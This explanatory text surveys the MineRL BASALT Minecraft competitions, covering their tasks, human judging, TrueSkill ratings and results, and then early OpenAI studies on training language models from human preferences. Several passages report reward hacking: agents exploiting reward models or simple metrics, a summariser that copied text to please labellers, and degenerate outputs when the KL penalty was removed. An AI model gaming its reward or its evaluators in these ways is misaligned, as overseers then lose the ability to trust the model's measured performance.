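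### Four tasks described in words

Each task consists of a short description and a Minecraft environment. After every action the environment returns a new picture of the game, as an Atari emulator would, but it never returns a reward. Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback*, reprint the instructions that participants received in 2022:

- FindCave: the agent starts on a plain, looks for a cave and ends the episode once it is inside. It may not dig down from the surface. It has three minutes, or 3,600 steps.
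- MakeWaterfall: the agent starts in the mountains with a bucket of water and some tools. It builds a beautiful waterfall, then finds a good spot and takes a scenic picture of it, all within five minutes.
- CreateVillageAnimalPen: the agent has five minutes to build a pen beside a village house. The pen needs a gate and at least two animals of one kind, with no other kind inside. The agent starts with fences and with food to lure the animals, and must not harm the village.
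- BuildVillageHouse: the agent has 12 minutes to build a house in the style of the village, again without harming it. It then turns around slowly so that a viewer can see the walls and roof.

Minecraft has no camera, so the last thing the agent sees before it ends the episode counts as its photograph. Agents ended the episode by throwing a snowball in 2021 and by pressing the Escape key in 2022.

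Someone with access to the game's internal data could easily check some of these requirements, such as whether there are two cows inside a fence. Others are much harder. In the house instructions, the organisers prefer slight deviations from the neighbouring houses to an exact copy, so a program that measured similarity block by block would wrongly favour exact copies. The instructions explain harm to the village only through examples, such as damaging farms, attacking villagers and taking animals from existing pens.

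Participants also receive recordings of people doing the tasks, which they can use or ignore. There were 40 to 80 recordings per task in 2021. *BEDD*, the later dataset, has nearly 14,000 videos.

### Why Minecraft

Shah and colleagues chose Minecraft mainly because people pursue a wide range of goals in it. Players also combine simple actions into larger projects, which leaves room for harder tasks later. The organisers hoped that agents would eventually follow instructions in everyday language on public servers while respecting the players' customs.

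Minecraft also has practical advantages. MineRL Diamond, the sister competition, already had software for recording people's play. The game generates each world from a number called the seed, so organisers can easily test an agent in a world it has never visited. According to VentureBeat's *BASALT Minecraft competition aims to advance reinforcement learning*, the researchers also considered the game easy to understand, because its tools work like real ones and its goals include building a shelter. That makes it easier to find judges.

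### Almost any method allowed

MineRL Diamond restricts participants' methods to stop them from building their own knowledge of the game into the agent, whereas BASALT participants can write scripts, label images by hand or collect extra demonstrations.

The main exception is that participants may not extract extra information from the Minecraft simulator, because developers working outside games usually have no perfect simulator to consult. AIcrowd, which hosted the competition, gives two examples of forbidden information: the distance to a tree and a list of all the blocks around the agent. An agent has to work these out from what it sees.

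The rule also applies during training. Participants may not use simulator data on whether the agent is in a village as a reward, even if the finished agent sees only pictures. They may, however, train a network to recognise villages in those pictures.

Shah, Wang and colleagues (2022) report in *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* that participants asked hardly any questions about the rules. A hand-built agent could still rank highly, so the organisers offered separate prizes for creative research, partly to encourage teams to keep to the competition's purpose.

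### Two videos and a judge

Organisers test each submitted agent in worlds it did not train in and record its attempts on video. *BEDD* now specifies 11 seeds per task for these worlds. It also publishes the seeds, so the test remains fair only if researchers keep them out of training.

A judge reads the task description, looks at examples of good performances, and watches videos of two agents attempting the task. The judge then picks the better attempt or calls a draw. Both agents start from the same place in the same world, so neither can win merely because it started closer to a cave.

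In 2021 the judging had two stages. During the submission period, participants and visitors to the website compared videos for a public leaderboard. Paid contractors then judged the leading entries, and because they were not competing, the risk of sabotage was lower. Shah and colleagues had estimated that paid judging would cost about $100 per submission, too much to repeat every time a team changed its agent.

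In 2022 the organisers recruited judges through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. Judges needed at least 10,000 completed tasks and an acceptance rate of 99% or more. They also had to pass a quiz on Minecraft, with questions such as which creatures can hurt a player, and justify each choice they made as judges in at least 100 characters. The organisers used these justifications to find and remove 417 careless answers, which left 3,049. A comparison took about five minutes on average, and the whole evaluation cost nearly $15,000.

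### Turning matches into ratings

BASALT treats each comparison as a match and rates the agents with TrueSkill, which Microsoft researchers developed to pair players of similar ability in online games. Herbrich, Minka and Graepel, in *TrueSkill*, assume that each player has a fixed skill $s$ but performs a little better or worse than that in any one match. The performance follows a bell curve centred on $s$ with standard deviation $\beta$, and the better performance wins. If there are no draws, the probability that player 1 beats player 2 is

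$$P(1 \text{ beats } 2) = \Phi\left(\frac{s_1 - s_2}{\sqrt{2}\,\beta}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a draw from the standard bell curve falls below $z$. The $\sqrt{2}$ is there because both performances vary.

On the scale Microsoft used for its Xbox service, $\beta$ is 25/6, or about 4.17. If a player is 5 points more skilled than an opponent, the value inside the brackets is $5 / (1.414 \times 4.17)$, or about 0.85, and the player wins about 80% of the time. A 10-point lead raises this to about 96%.

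TrueSkill's formula closely resembles the Bradley-Terry model that reward models use, but has a bell curve in place of the exponentials. The grading therefore relies on an assumption about judges similar to the one behind many of the training methods, but applies it to whole agents rather than to clips.

Nobody knows the true skills, so TrueSkill keeps an estimate of each one and a standard deviation for its uncertainty. On the Xbox scale, a new player starts at 25 with an uncertainty of 8.3. If two new players meet and draws are impossible, the winner rises to about 29.2, the loser drops to about 20.8, and both uncertainties fall to about 7.2. A surprising result changes the ratings more than an expected one. TrueSkill treats a draw as a match in which the two performances differed by less than a set margin, so a draw brings unequal ratings closer together.

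BASALT's software also uses the uncertainty to choose the next match. A match between a very strong agent and a very weak one provides little information, because the result is nearly certain, so the software picks the pairs whose matches should reduce the uncertainty most. *BEDD* gives this uncertainty as one reason for preferring TrueSkill to Elo, the chess rating system, which does not track it. *BEDD* also argues against scoring each agent separately, because it is hard to decide how many marks to give an agent that completes only part of a task.

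In 2021 the organisers needed thousands of comparisons to get a reasonably stable ranking. Even then, the uncertainty in an agent's rating on a single task was typically about 0.7.

### Combining the four tasks

Each agent gets a rating for each of the four tasks, and the organisers combine these into a final score. They originally planned to subtract the task's average rating from each agent's rating, divide by the standard deviation of the task's ratings, and average the results over the tasks. This stops a task with widely spread ratings from deciding the competition.

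The plan fails when all the agents perform about equally well on a task. Suppose three agents have ratings of 0.1, 0 and −0.1. Their mean is 0 and their standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.1^2 + 0^2 + (-0.1)^2}{3}} \approx 0.082$$

Dividing by 0.082 turns the ratings into 1.22, 0 and −1.22. This makes the differences 12 times as large, although a gap of 0.1 between the original ratings means almost nothing when each has an uncertainty of 0.7.

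The organisers therefore never divided by less than 1. In the final version, a rating of $x$ becomes

$$\frac{x - \mu}{\max(\sigma, 1)}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the agents' ratings on that task. The three ratings in the example stay at 0.1, 0 and −0.1.

The floor can change which agent wins. Suppose the same three agents also do a second task, on which they really differ, and get ratings of 0, 2 and −2. The standard deviation of these ratings is 1.63, so the floor does not affect that task.

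| Agent | Rating on task 1 | Rating on task 2 | Final score without floor | Final score with floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0 | 0.61 | 0.05 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| C | −0.1 | −2 | −1.22 | −0.66 |

Without the floor, A's lead of 0.1 on the first task would count for as much as B's lead of 2 on the second, and the two agents would tie, but with it B wins clearly. The organisers used the same formula in 2022.

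### Retraining the finalists

Teams submit a trained agent and the code that trained it. The organisers read the leading teams' code and rerun it, with at most four days of computing and ten hours of live human feedback across all four tasks. Each team decides how to divide this time between the tasks.

The organisers first delete any file over 30 megabytes from the submission, so that a team cannot include a network it has already trained. Contractors then supply the feedback over the internet, so the code must handle network delays and may have to wait hours for an answer. An English speaker must also be able to learn to use its interface from at most ten pages of written instructions.

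The organisers rank the original agent and use the retrained one only to check that the two behave similarly. Without this check, a team could break the rules while training its agent, then submit code that appears to follow them and claim that the code produced the agent. A team whose code produces a much worse agent faces disqualification, but this did not happen in 2021.

The limits also keep the competition affordable and favor methods that use feedback efficiently. Ten hours of feedback would provide 7,500 comparisons at the 750 labels an hour that Ibarz and colleagues assumed for Atari. That is about 1,900 per task, whereas their largest Atari runs used 6,800 for a single game. Minecraft clips would probably take longer to judge, since the clips of less than two seconds used for Atari would show very little of a house being built.

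### Limits of human judging

The scores are not exactly repeatable, because different people may judge the same two videos differently. Shah and colleagues expected a second round of judging to give similar but not identical scores. If the errors are independent, an uncertainty of 0.7 on each task becomes at most 0.35 in the average of four tasks, and at most about 0.5 in the difference between two teams' averages. A gap of 0.1 between two final scores could therefore easily be luck. The organisers thought that repeating the 2021 evaluation might have changed the order of the top three teams.

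More matches reduce this kind of error, but they don't correct a bias that the judges share. Judges may care too much about something unimportant or overlook something that matters. They watch the game from the agent's viewpoint, so they could miss off-screen damage to a village. Shah and colleagues did not consider bias a major problem for a competition, since participants know they have to satisfy the judges. It is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to use the ranking as evidence that agents followed the instructions.

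A rating also doesn't show why a player did well or badly, so the 2022 judges answered specific questions, such as whether the player created a waterfall and which player took the better picture. *BEDD* recommends checking that an agent acting at random does badly on all of these questions except the one about harm, since an agent that achieves nothing will usually leave the village intact. A good answer to one question can therefore be misleading on its own.

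Finally, ratings are meaningful only within the group of agents that the judges compared, because TrueSkill's formula, like the Bradley-Terry one, depends only on differences between ratings. The final scores also depend on who else enters. In the example above, ratings of 0, 2 and −2 gave agent A a score of 0 on the second task. If a fourth agent joined with a rating of −4, A's score would rise to 0.45 although A had not improved. A team that scores 0.5 one year and 0.7 the next may therefore have made no progress, and even the winner may be bad at the task.

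Comparing new agents with a fixed set of old ones solves part of this problem. *BEDD* supplies videos and judgements for 17 players, including an agent that acts at random and two human experts. Researchers can have judges compare a new agent with these recordings to see how close it comes to a person.

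## What the BASALT competitions found

The organisers expected that learning from people would take less effort than building an agent by hand, but in both years the winning team scripted much of its agent's behaviour. The retrospectives describe three entries that tried to learn a reward from preferences. In one, the reward model made no visible difference, and the other two finished slightly below a simple imitation baseline.

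### Scripts and imitation in 2021

About 300 people registered for the first competition, and 10 teams submitted agents for all four tasks. The organisers entered a baseline of their own, an agent trained by behavioural cloning on the demonstrations. Shah and colleagues report these scores for the top four teams and the baseline:

| Task | KAIROS | obsidian | NotYourRL | mina | Cloning baseline |
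|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FindCave | −0.23 | 1.07 | 0.44 | 0.80 | −0.26 |
| MakeWaterfall | 2.81 | 0.21 | 0.13 | −0.71 | −0.43 |
| Animal pen | 0.15 | 1.00 | 1.59 | −0.08 | −0.04 |
| House | −0.06 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.18 | −0.12 |
| Final score | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.05 | −0.21 |

KAIROS won because of its score on the waterfall task. Its average over the other three tasks was −0.05, only slightly better than the baseline's −0.14. No entry made much progress on the house-building task, where all the scores fell between −0.12 and 0.18, a range well inside the typical uncertainty of 0.7 in a single rating. Even on FindCave, which the organisers had meant to be easy, the best agents succeeded far less often than people.

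A hand-written controller switched the KAIROS agent between subtasks. A neural network trained on about 82,000 human-labelled images sorted what the agent saw into 12 categories, such as caves, mountains and animals. Another component estimated the agent's position from its actions and Minecraft's walking speed. A network trained by imitation walked the agent to a promising place, and scripts controlled most of its other behaviour. In FindCave, for example, a script ended the episode once the classifier was confident that the agent was inside a cave. People labelled what was on the screen but never said which behaviour was better. The agent also won a separate prize for the most human-like behaviour.

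The second-placed team, obsidian, used only the demonstrations, without labels or scripts for the subtasks. Its algorithm, IQ-Learn, estimates how valuable each action is in each situation, and those estimates imply both a policy and a reward function. The team gave the network a memory, which helped with behaviour that takes many steps, such as swimming. In MakeWaterfall, the agent learned to stay near its waterfall and end the episode there, whereas similar agents without a memory tended to wander off.

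### The reward model that NotYourRL dropped

The third-placed team, NotYourRL, followed the method that Ibarz and colleagues had used on Atari, which combines demonstrations with a reward model trained on preferences. The team ran short of time, so it generated the preferences with three rules instead of asking people:

- A clip of a human player beats a clip of the agent.
- A clip of the agent beats a clip of random play.
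- A clip from later in an episode beats an earlier one.

The reward model predicted the preferred clip with over 80% accuracy in all four tasks. But training on its rewards did not visibly improve the agent, so the team submitted the network trained by imitation alone.

Shah and colleagues suggest that the better and worse clips were easy to tell apart but carried too little information about the task. The rules are the same for every task, and none mentions caves, water or fences. A model could satisfy the first two fairly often by recognising steady camera movement, and it would then reward that movement whether the agent was meant to be building a pen or a house. The 80% measures agreement with the rules, so it is weak evidence of whether the model understood the task. Tien and colleagues found a similar problem in their robot experiments, where agents learned the wrong behaviour from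 reward models with accuracy above 90%.

Another possibility is that the reward was usable but the agent failed to maximise it. On Atari, Ibarz and colleagues could distinguish between these explanations by plotting predicted reward against the game score, but NotYourRL had only videos to look at. The organisers thought that real human feedback would most likely have made the reward model more useful, but nobody tested this. None of the top teams used live human feedback, although the rules allowed it.

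### Starting from a pretrained model in 2022

For the second competition, the organisers gave every team Video PreTraining (VPT), an OpenAI model that had learned to play Minecraft by imitating people in YouTube videos. Teams were to train it further with human feedback. The number of teams rose from 37 to 63, and submissions rose from 271 to 504.

Milani and colleagues also had judges compare the agents with two human experts, a random agent and a new baseline, which was VPT with further behavioural cloning on the demonstrations.

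| Player | FindCave | MakeWaterfall | Animal pen | House | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human expert A | 2.52 | 2.42 | 2.46 | 2.34 | 2.43 |
| Human expert B | 1.94 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 2.28 | 2.17 |
| GoUp (1st) | 0.31 | 1.21 | 0.28 | 1.11 | 0.73 |
| UniTeam (2nd) | 0.56 | −0.10 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| Voggite (3rd) | 0.21 | 0.43 | −0.20 | −0.18 | 0.06 |
| Cloning baseline | −0.43 | −0.23 | −0.19 | −0.42 | −0.32 |
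| KAIROS | −0.35 | −0.32 | −0.41 | −0.36 | −0.36 |
| KABasalt | −0.57 | −0.23 | −0.41 | −0.31 | −0.38 |
| Random agent | −1.80 | −1.29 | −1.14 | −1.16 | −1.35 |

(The text of the same paper gives GoUp's score as 2.09, but 0.73 is the average of its four task scores.)

GoUp split each task into a part that people could write as code and a part that needed machine learning. A version of VPT moved the agent around. Networks trained on nearly 26,000 labelled images detected caves, animals, flat ground and mountain tops, and scripts took over once the networks had found the target. To build a house, the agent ran fixed sequences of actions for the pillars, walls and doors, and lined itself up by detecting straight edges in the image. With this method, GoUp scored 1.11 on the house task, while the next best team in the table scored 0.04.

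UniTeam's agent searched the demonstrations for the situation most similar to its own and copied what the person had done next. It searched again after 128 steps, or sooner if the two situations had become too different. This worked best for finding caves. Voggite improved on the cloning baseline by giving more weight to rare but important actions, such as emptying the bucket, and by changing the agent's behaviour by hand after it took one. In the thesis *Spatial Reasoning and Planning for Deep Embodied Agents* (2024), Voggite's developer, Ishida, reports that the agent made a waterfall in many of its runs.

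Two entries followed the competition's purpose more closely. KAIROS, the previous year's winner, gave up its scripts and extended IQ-Learn with human preferences. People compared videos of the agent while it trained, and the team fitted a Bradley-Terry reward model to those comparisons. The agent then learned from both that reward and the demonstrations. KABasalt planned to train its agent first by imitation and then on a reward model, and spent much of its effort getting VPT to work with existing reinforcement learning software.

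Both agents finished just below the cloning baseline. These ratings are too noisy for gaps of 0.04 and 0.06 to show that preferences made the agents worse. The leaderboard also doesn't include either agent without its preference training, which would be the proper comparison. But the results show no sign of a benefit, so a team that wanted to win had little reason to copy their approach. First prize was $7,000. The competition's advisers could each award $1,000 for research, and two chose KABasalt and one chose KAIROS.

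### Draws between agents that both fail

In 2021, judges called 80% of the comparisons a draw. In 2022, they did so for 28% of comparisons in FindCave, 31% in MakeWaterfall and 44% in each of the two building tasks. A developer learns very little from a draw between two agents that both failed, so a fall this large would be good news if it meant that the agents had improved.

Milani and colleagues report better performance, but note that the change of judges, from a small pool of contractors to 65 Mechanical Turk workers, may explain the difference. The mix of players may also have mattered. The 2022 matches included two human experts and a random agent, and a judge would usually find it easy to choose between an expert and an agent that never places a block. The 2021 leaderboard lists no such players.

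VPT made a visible difference in the videos. All the 2022 agents could get around the Minecraft world, and they differed mainly in whether they could place blocks and act coherently. The organisers had to collect more answers for the two building tasks before the ratings settled, because judges found so many of those attempts equally good or equally bad.

### Developing without a score

Shah and colleagues offer several reasons for the low turnout in 2021. The submission system was awkward, partly because it handled four tasks, and even the easiest task was hard. They also think learning from human feedback is difficult to approach because participants have no reward function and so cannot easily judge whether a change to their agent has helped.

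A rough calculation shows the size of this problem. Suppose a team changes its agent, and judges who have a preference choose the new version 60% of the time. With $n$ such choices, the standard error of the win rate is about

$$\frac{0.5}{\sqrt{n}}$$

so the team needs about 100 of them before 60% is two standard errors above an even split. If 80% of comparisons are draws, it has to collect 500. At five minutes each, that is more than 40 hours of watching videos to check one change on one task. At the overall draw rate of 2022, which was 37%, it would still take about 13 hours. A team working on Pong can run the new agent overnight and read off the score.

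The public leaderboard did not spare teams this work, because it had too few comparisons to be reliable, and the final ranking was completely different. Teams that relied on it were therefore choosing between versions of their agents partly at random. MineRL Diamond, the sister competition with a known reward, had about 450 registered participants and 1,190 submissions, or 2.6 per participant, compared with 0.9 for BASALT. One would expect this gap if BASALT participants could not tell what to try next, although the competitions also differed in other ways. Only about five BASALT teams used a method of their own, and the rest modified or extended the organisers' baseline.

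### A rewarded task and a dataset of judgements

For 2022, the organisers added an introductory task with an explicit reward, so that newcomers could learn the software while seeing their progress. In this task, ObtainDiamondShovel, the agent earns points at each new stage on the way to crafting a diamond shovel, and 2,048 points for the shovel itself. Each agent was scored on its best of 20 games. The organisers credit the task with part of the rise in submissions. However, the number of competitive entries hardly changed, and they concluded that most of the additional teams were probably less experienced.

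Although BASALT was built to get away from known rewards, its organisers recommended this hidden-score test for practice. *BEDD*, released in 2023, keeps the task so that developers can test ideas quickly, and suggests that its known reward may help them develop reward models.

The dataset's larger contribution is the human judging from 2022. Judges spent 273 hours making 3,049 comparisons, which, together with their answers to more specific questions, come to 27,905 separate judgements. A developer could use these to train a reward model or an automatic judge that gives quick feedback during development. *BEDD* recommends adding automatic judging but still requires people for the final evaluation.

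The answers to specific questions also show differences that are not visible in the ratings. GoUp's agent made waterfalls almost as reliably as the human experts, but it did much worse on every other question about that task, including whether it had chosen a good location and taken a good picture. Its scripts handled the part of the task that a programmer can define, but not the fuzzier goal of taking a scenic picture.

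Without a score, even the demonstrations are hard to check. *BEDD* counts a demonstration as successful if the player ended the episode instead of dying or running out of time, and 95% met that standard. The count includes a player who ended a cave search in under two seconds, probably by a misclick. It leaves out many episodes in which one player found a cave, kept exploring it and then looked for others. *BEDD* also offers simple measures for tracking an agent's training, such as the distance it moves and the number of blocks it places, but warns that an agent could easily exploit them if developers used them as rewards.

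### Results on the same tasks in 2026

Researchers still use the four tasks. *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (Ryu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a method called Mirror on them. One of its networks, the video planner, generates a short video of what a competent player would see next. The planner learned from 2,946 hours of Minecraft videos and then from recordings of people doing each BASALT task. Another network predicts which key presses and mouse movements would produce the planned video. It starts with no knowledge, tries to follow the plan, and learns from what its actions did. This training took five hours of play per task and used no rewards or human judgements of the agent's behaviour.

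| Player | FindCave | MakeWaterfall | Animal pen | House |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 95% | 100% | 95% | 100% |
| Mirror | 82% | 36% | 0% | 0% |
| Mirror, trained on recorded human actions | 91% | 45% | 0% | 0% |
| UniTeam | 64% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GoUp | 36% | 36% | 18% | 91% |
| Cloning baseline | 27% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Four recent agents built on vision-language models found a cave in 36% to 45% of attempts and completed none of the other tasks. Four years after the second competition, GoUp's scripts are still the only entry in the comparison that builds a pen or a house.

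The agents' percentages correspond to whole numbers of successes in 11 attempts, which matches the 11 test worlds *BEDD* specifies for each task. Mirror therefore beat UniTeam in FindCave by nine successes to seven, a gap that could easily be luck. Ryu and colleagues ran 128 hour-long episodes when they tested Mirror on collecting diamonds, which code can check.

The Mirror team believes its method is the first to complete MakeWaterfall through learned behaviour alone. Whether it is the first may depend on how strictly one defines success, because obsidian's agent learned in 2021 to place a waterfall and end the episode beside it, without a script for the task.

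Ryu and colleagues also report success rates, whereas BASALT used human comparisons, and the two measures can give very different impressions. GoUp built a house in 91% of attempts, close to the human rate of 100%. In 2022, the judges rated its houses at 1.11. That was above most teams, which scored near zero, and the random agent, at −1.16, but well below the experts, at about 2.3. A house can count as complete and still look clearly worse than one a person built, and a success rate doesn't capture that difference or much of what made the task fuzzy.

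### Language models as judges

Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2023) say in *MCU* that relying on human judges limits how far *BEDD* can grow. Their benchmark, published at a conference in 2025, has 3,452 short Minecraft tasks, and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that can interpret images, grades the attempts. The model first writes criteria for a task under six headings, such as progress, efficiency and creativity. It then looks at every 30th frame of a video of the attempt, cites evidence for each criterion, and gives a mark from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25.

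To check these marks, Zheng and colleagues had 20 expert players judge the same videos. They report 91.5% agreement on which of two attempts was better, averaged across the six headings. Agreement was 84% on task progress, the heading closest to a judgement of who did the task better. Both figures are F1 scores, which measure accuracy by penalising missed answers as well as wrong ones. Agreement on progress varied by type of task, from 62% for crafting to 100% for exploring.

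These figures come from 236 pairs on which the experts had a preference. Zheng and colleagues left out the pairs that the experts called tied or equally bad. BASALT's judges called 37% of comparisons draws in 2022 and 80% in 2021, so an automatic judge for BASALT would often have to judge the kind of pair that this test excluded.

GPT-4o's marks for single videos are more reassuring, because they agree with a person's marks nearly as well as another person's do. The correlation between GPT-4o's marks and a person's was 0.78 for progress and 0.63 for creativity, compared with 0.83 and 0.69 between two people. Agreement was lower on creativity in both cases. Labelling with GPT-4o costs about an eighth as much as human labelling.

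Agents did poorly on *MCU*'s waterfall task, with progress marks from 0.05 to 0.25. Simple exploring earned them 0.70 to 0.95.

An automatic judge can also serve as a reward, as Shah had pointed out. *MCU*'s software lets researchers train agents on GPT-4o's marks, which could be very useful to developers who have no programmatic score. But Zheng and colleagues measured GPT-4o's agreement with people on recordings of humans and existing agents. An agent trained on GPT-4o's marks might find behaviour that the model marks highly and people do not, as happened when Atari agents trained on frozen reward models.

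Much of the more recent work avoids fuzzy tasks. *JARVIS-VLA* (2025) uses only *MCU*'s tasks on mining blocks, killing creatures, crafting and smelting, whose results code can count. *MineEvolve* (2026) reports success rates on 70 *MCU* tasks, grouped by the material involved. With one language model as its planner, its agent completed 98% of the tasks with wooden items, 15% of those with diamond and 50% overall. *MC-EvoBench* (2026) has 80 tasks with exact conditions for success, such as holding at least four oak planks. *VoyagerVision* (2025) does include open-ended building, and counts the different buildings its agent completes, an average of 2.75 in 50 rounds.

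### Whether BASALT advanced reward learning

The BASALT competitions did more to show how hard it is to develop an agent without a score than to improve reward learning. The best results came from scripts, image labels, imitation and pretraining on video. Obsidian's second place is good evidence that an agent can learn a task from demonstrations, but no leading entry ranked highly because of a reward model trained on people's preferences.

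These three attempts are much weaker evidence that such reward models cannot work on fuzzy tasks. NotYourRL never asked a person for a preference. KAIROS and KABasalt worked under the competition's limits on feedback and computing, and KABasalt was still fixing incompatible software.

The agents were also too weak for the hard-to-specify parts of the tasks to matter much. The entries differed mostly in whether they could find a target and place blocks. A reward model can teach an agent which of two houses people prefer only if the agent sometimes builds a house. When neither agent in a comparison has built anything, the judge has no basis for choosing between them. Ibarz and colleagues had met the same obstacle in Montezuma's Revenge.

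That also explains why learning did not work for the house as the organisers had bet it would. When an agent cannot yet build a wall, the quickest way to improve it is to script wall-building. Human preferences would help more if the agent could already build several kinds of house and needed to know which one suited the village.

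## Human feedback on language models

A language model can write several passable summaries of the same article, so a judge can choose between them on quality. BASALT's judges often couldn't do this because neither agent had built anything. The model learns to write during pretraining, by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large collection of text. It learns to imitate whatever people have written, good or bad, so it doesn't learn from pretraining which of its possible answers a user would want.

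OpenAI researchers applied the Atari method to text in three studies between 2019 and 2022. Several of them had worked on the Atari experiments. The models are now obsolete, but the studies still show how the method behaves on tasks with no built-in score.

### From clips to continuations

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues further trained GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters, on four tasks. In two of them, the model continued a short book excerpt for about a sentence, in either a positive or a vividly descriptive style. In the other two, it summarised Reddit posts or news articles. Labellers from Scale AI, a data-labelling company, read each text with four possible continuations or summaries and picked the best one.

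Offering four options gets more out of each reading of the text, and the formula for two clips extends easily to four. If the reward model gives answer $i$ the reward $r_i$, the predicted probability that the labeller picks answer $b$ is

$$P(b) = \frac{e^{r_b}}{e^{r_0} + e^{r_1} + e^{r_2} + e^{r_3}}$$

and training reduces the same cross-entropy loss as before. As *GPT-2 preference learning*, an independent account of experiments with the method, puts it, the sequences that people compare need not be video and can be text. The reward model began as a copy of GPT-2, so it could already read when the first label arrived. An Atari reward model has to learn what a paddle looks like.

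Research on language models used whole answers instead of clips. The language model writes an answer and receives one reward for all of it, and the episode ends. The unknown offset is then no longer a problem, because adding a constant to the reward model's output changes every answer's reward by the same amount, regardless of length.

Ziegler and colleagues first ran a test in which the true reward was known but hidden from the language model. The reward came from a network trained to tell positive Amazon reviews from negative ones, and a program simulated human choices by always picking the continuation this network rated highest. With 20,000 to 60,000 simulated choices, a smaller version of GPT-2 scored nearly as well as when it trained directly on the network's ratings.

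The researchers then replaced the program with human labellers. After 5,000 human choices, labellers preferred the new model's continuations to the original's 88% of the time for the positive style and 86% for the descriptive one. Quadrupling the number of labels made little difference. Labellers also preferred the model trained on human choices to one trained on the review network in 77% of cases. The hidden-score test had shown that the method could recover a reward, but product reviews were a poor guide to what people find positive in a story, so grading both models by the hidden score would probably have reversed the labellers' ranking.

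### A penalty for drifting

The other main change was a penalty for moving away from the original model. If $\rho(y|x)$ is the probability that the original model gives answer $y$ to text $x$, and $\pi(y|x)$ is the probability under the model in training, the reward becomes

$$R(x, y) = r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\rho(y|x)}$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. An answer that the new model gives far more often than the original did loses reward. Averaged over the new model's answers, the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

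The best possible policy under this reward has a simple form. Define

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{\rho(y|x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

with $Z$ chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. The average of $R$ then equals $\beta \log Z - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi, \pi^*)$. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when $\pi$ and $\pi^*$ are the same, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum.

The ideal result of training is therefore the original model with its answers reweighted. If two answers differ by one unit of reward, the odds shift towards the higher-reward answer by a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$. This factor is 2.7 at $\beta = 1$ and about 22,000 at $\beta = 0.1$, the value that Ziegler and colleagues used for news summaries. In practice, their training stopped well short of the optimum, at least in the sentiment test, where they could estimate it. An answer with zero probability under the original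 model keeps zero probability, however much people would like it. A penalty like this would not help an agent with no useful starting behaviour.

The penalty also keeps the model's output similar to the text on which the reward model was trained. Without it, the model in the hidden-score test produced strings of words such as "easily easily easily", which the review network rated highly. In the style tasks, labellers judged only the style, and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

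A bug showed how much the penalty contributes. A code change reversed the sign of both the reward and the penalty, so the model was trained to produce the worst-rated text while staying close to natural language. The instructions told labellers to give very low ratings to sexually explicit continuations, so the model learned to continue every excerpt with fluent, sexually explicit text. The researchers were asleep during the run and found out when training had finished. They suggested giving labellers a way to stop a run.

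### Labellers who rewarded copying

Summarization needed far more labels, 60,000 for each dataset. To evaluate the results, three labellers compared pairs of summaries for 1,024 texts, and the majority decided which was better. The table gives the share of texts on which the majority preferred the model trained on human choices.

| Compared with | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 | 96% | 91% |
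| GPT-2 trained to imitate human summaries | 97% | 80% |
| Summaries written by people | 96% | 84% |
| The first three sentences of the text | 45% | 40% |

The last row shows that labellers preferred a copy of the text's first three sentences to anything else, though such copying takes no understanding of the text and no labels. This explains how a 2019 model could beat human writers a surprising 96% of the time. The trained model had learned to do something similar. It copied 71% of its sentences whole for Reddit posts and 98% for news, though it selected them well, usually skipping greetings and other preamble.

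In its announcement, *Fine-tuning GPT-2 from human preferences* (2019), OpenAI says it had asked labellers only to ensure accuracy, and copying is an easy way to be accurate. The researchers checked 30 summaries from each dataset and found that the trained model's were accurate in 26 and 29 cases, compared with 8 and 19 for the model that imitated human summaries. But accuracy doesn't explain why labellers preferred copied sentences to human-written summaries. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some labellers checked for copying because it was quick.

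The reward model had apparently learned what the labels contained. The mismatch arose earlier, because the researchers and the labellers had different ideas of a good summary. When choosing the best of four summaries, two researchers agreed about 60% of the time, but a researcher and a labeller agreed only about 40% of the time. Chance agreement would be 25%. Ziegler and colleagues call it perilous to evaluate a model with the same labellers who trained it, because training rewards the model for exploiting their habits. Comparison with the three-sentence baseline exposed the problem here, much as comparison with an uninformed baseline can in a game.

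### Summaries under closer supervision

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) kept the previous study's method and concentrated on label quality. They defined the task as writing summaries of Reddit posts that were as good as possible in the researchers' own judgement. The researchers didn't have time to make all the comparisons themselves, so they used labellers. They trained the labellers, answered their questions in a shared chat room and monitored how often the labellers' judgements matched their own. On pairs of summaries, labellers and researchers agreed 77% of the time, about as often as two researchers agreed with each other (73%).

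The Atari experiments had collected labels continuously during training. Stiennon and colleagues instead collected them in large batches and retrained between batches, because Ziegler and colleagues had found that continuous collection made it hard to catch poor labelling in time. The final dataset has 64,832 comparisons, about 12 times as many as Christiano and colleagues collected for one Atari game, and took thousands of hours to label.

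A model succeeded when people preferred its summary to the one written by the post's author. Because every model is compared with the same human summaries, adding a new competitor cannot change a model's result, as it can with BASALT's ratings. A model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on human feedback beat the human summaries 61% of the time. A model ten times larger, trained only to imitate human summaries, beat them 43% of the time.

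Part of the feedback models' advantage came from writing longer summaries, which can cover more of the post. To limit this effect, Stiennon and colleagues had kept only posts whose original summaries were 24 to 48 tokens long, and they adjusted for what remained. Length accounted for about a third of the gap between the feedback and imitation models with 6.7 billion parameters. After the adjustment, the larger feedback model still beat the original summaries about 65% of the time. It also summarised news articles almost as well as a model of the same size trained on news summaries, although it had been trained only on Reddit posts.

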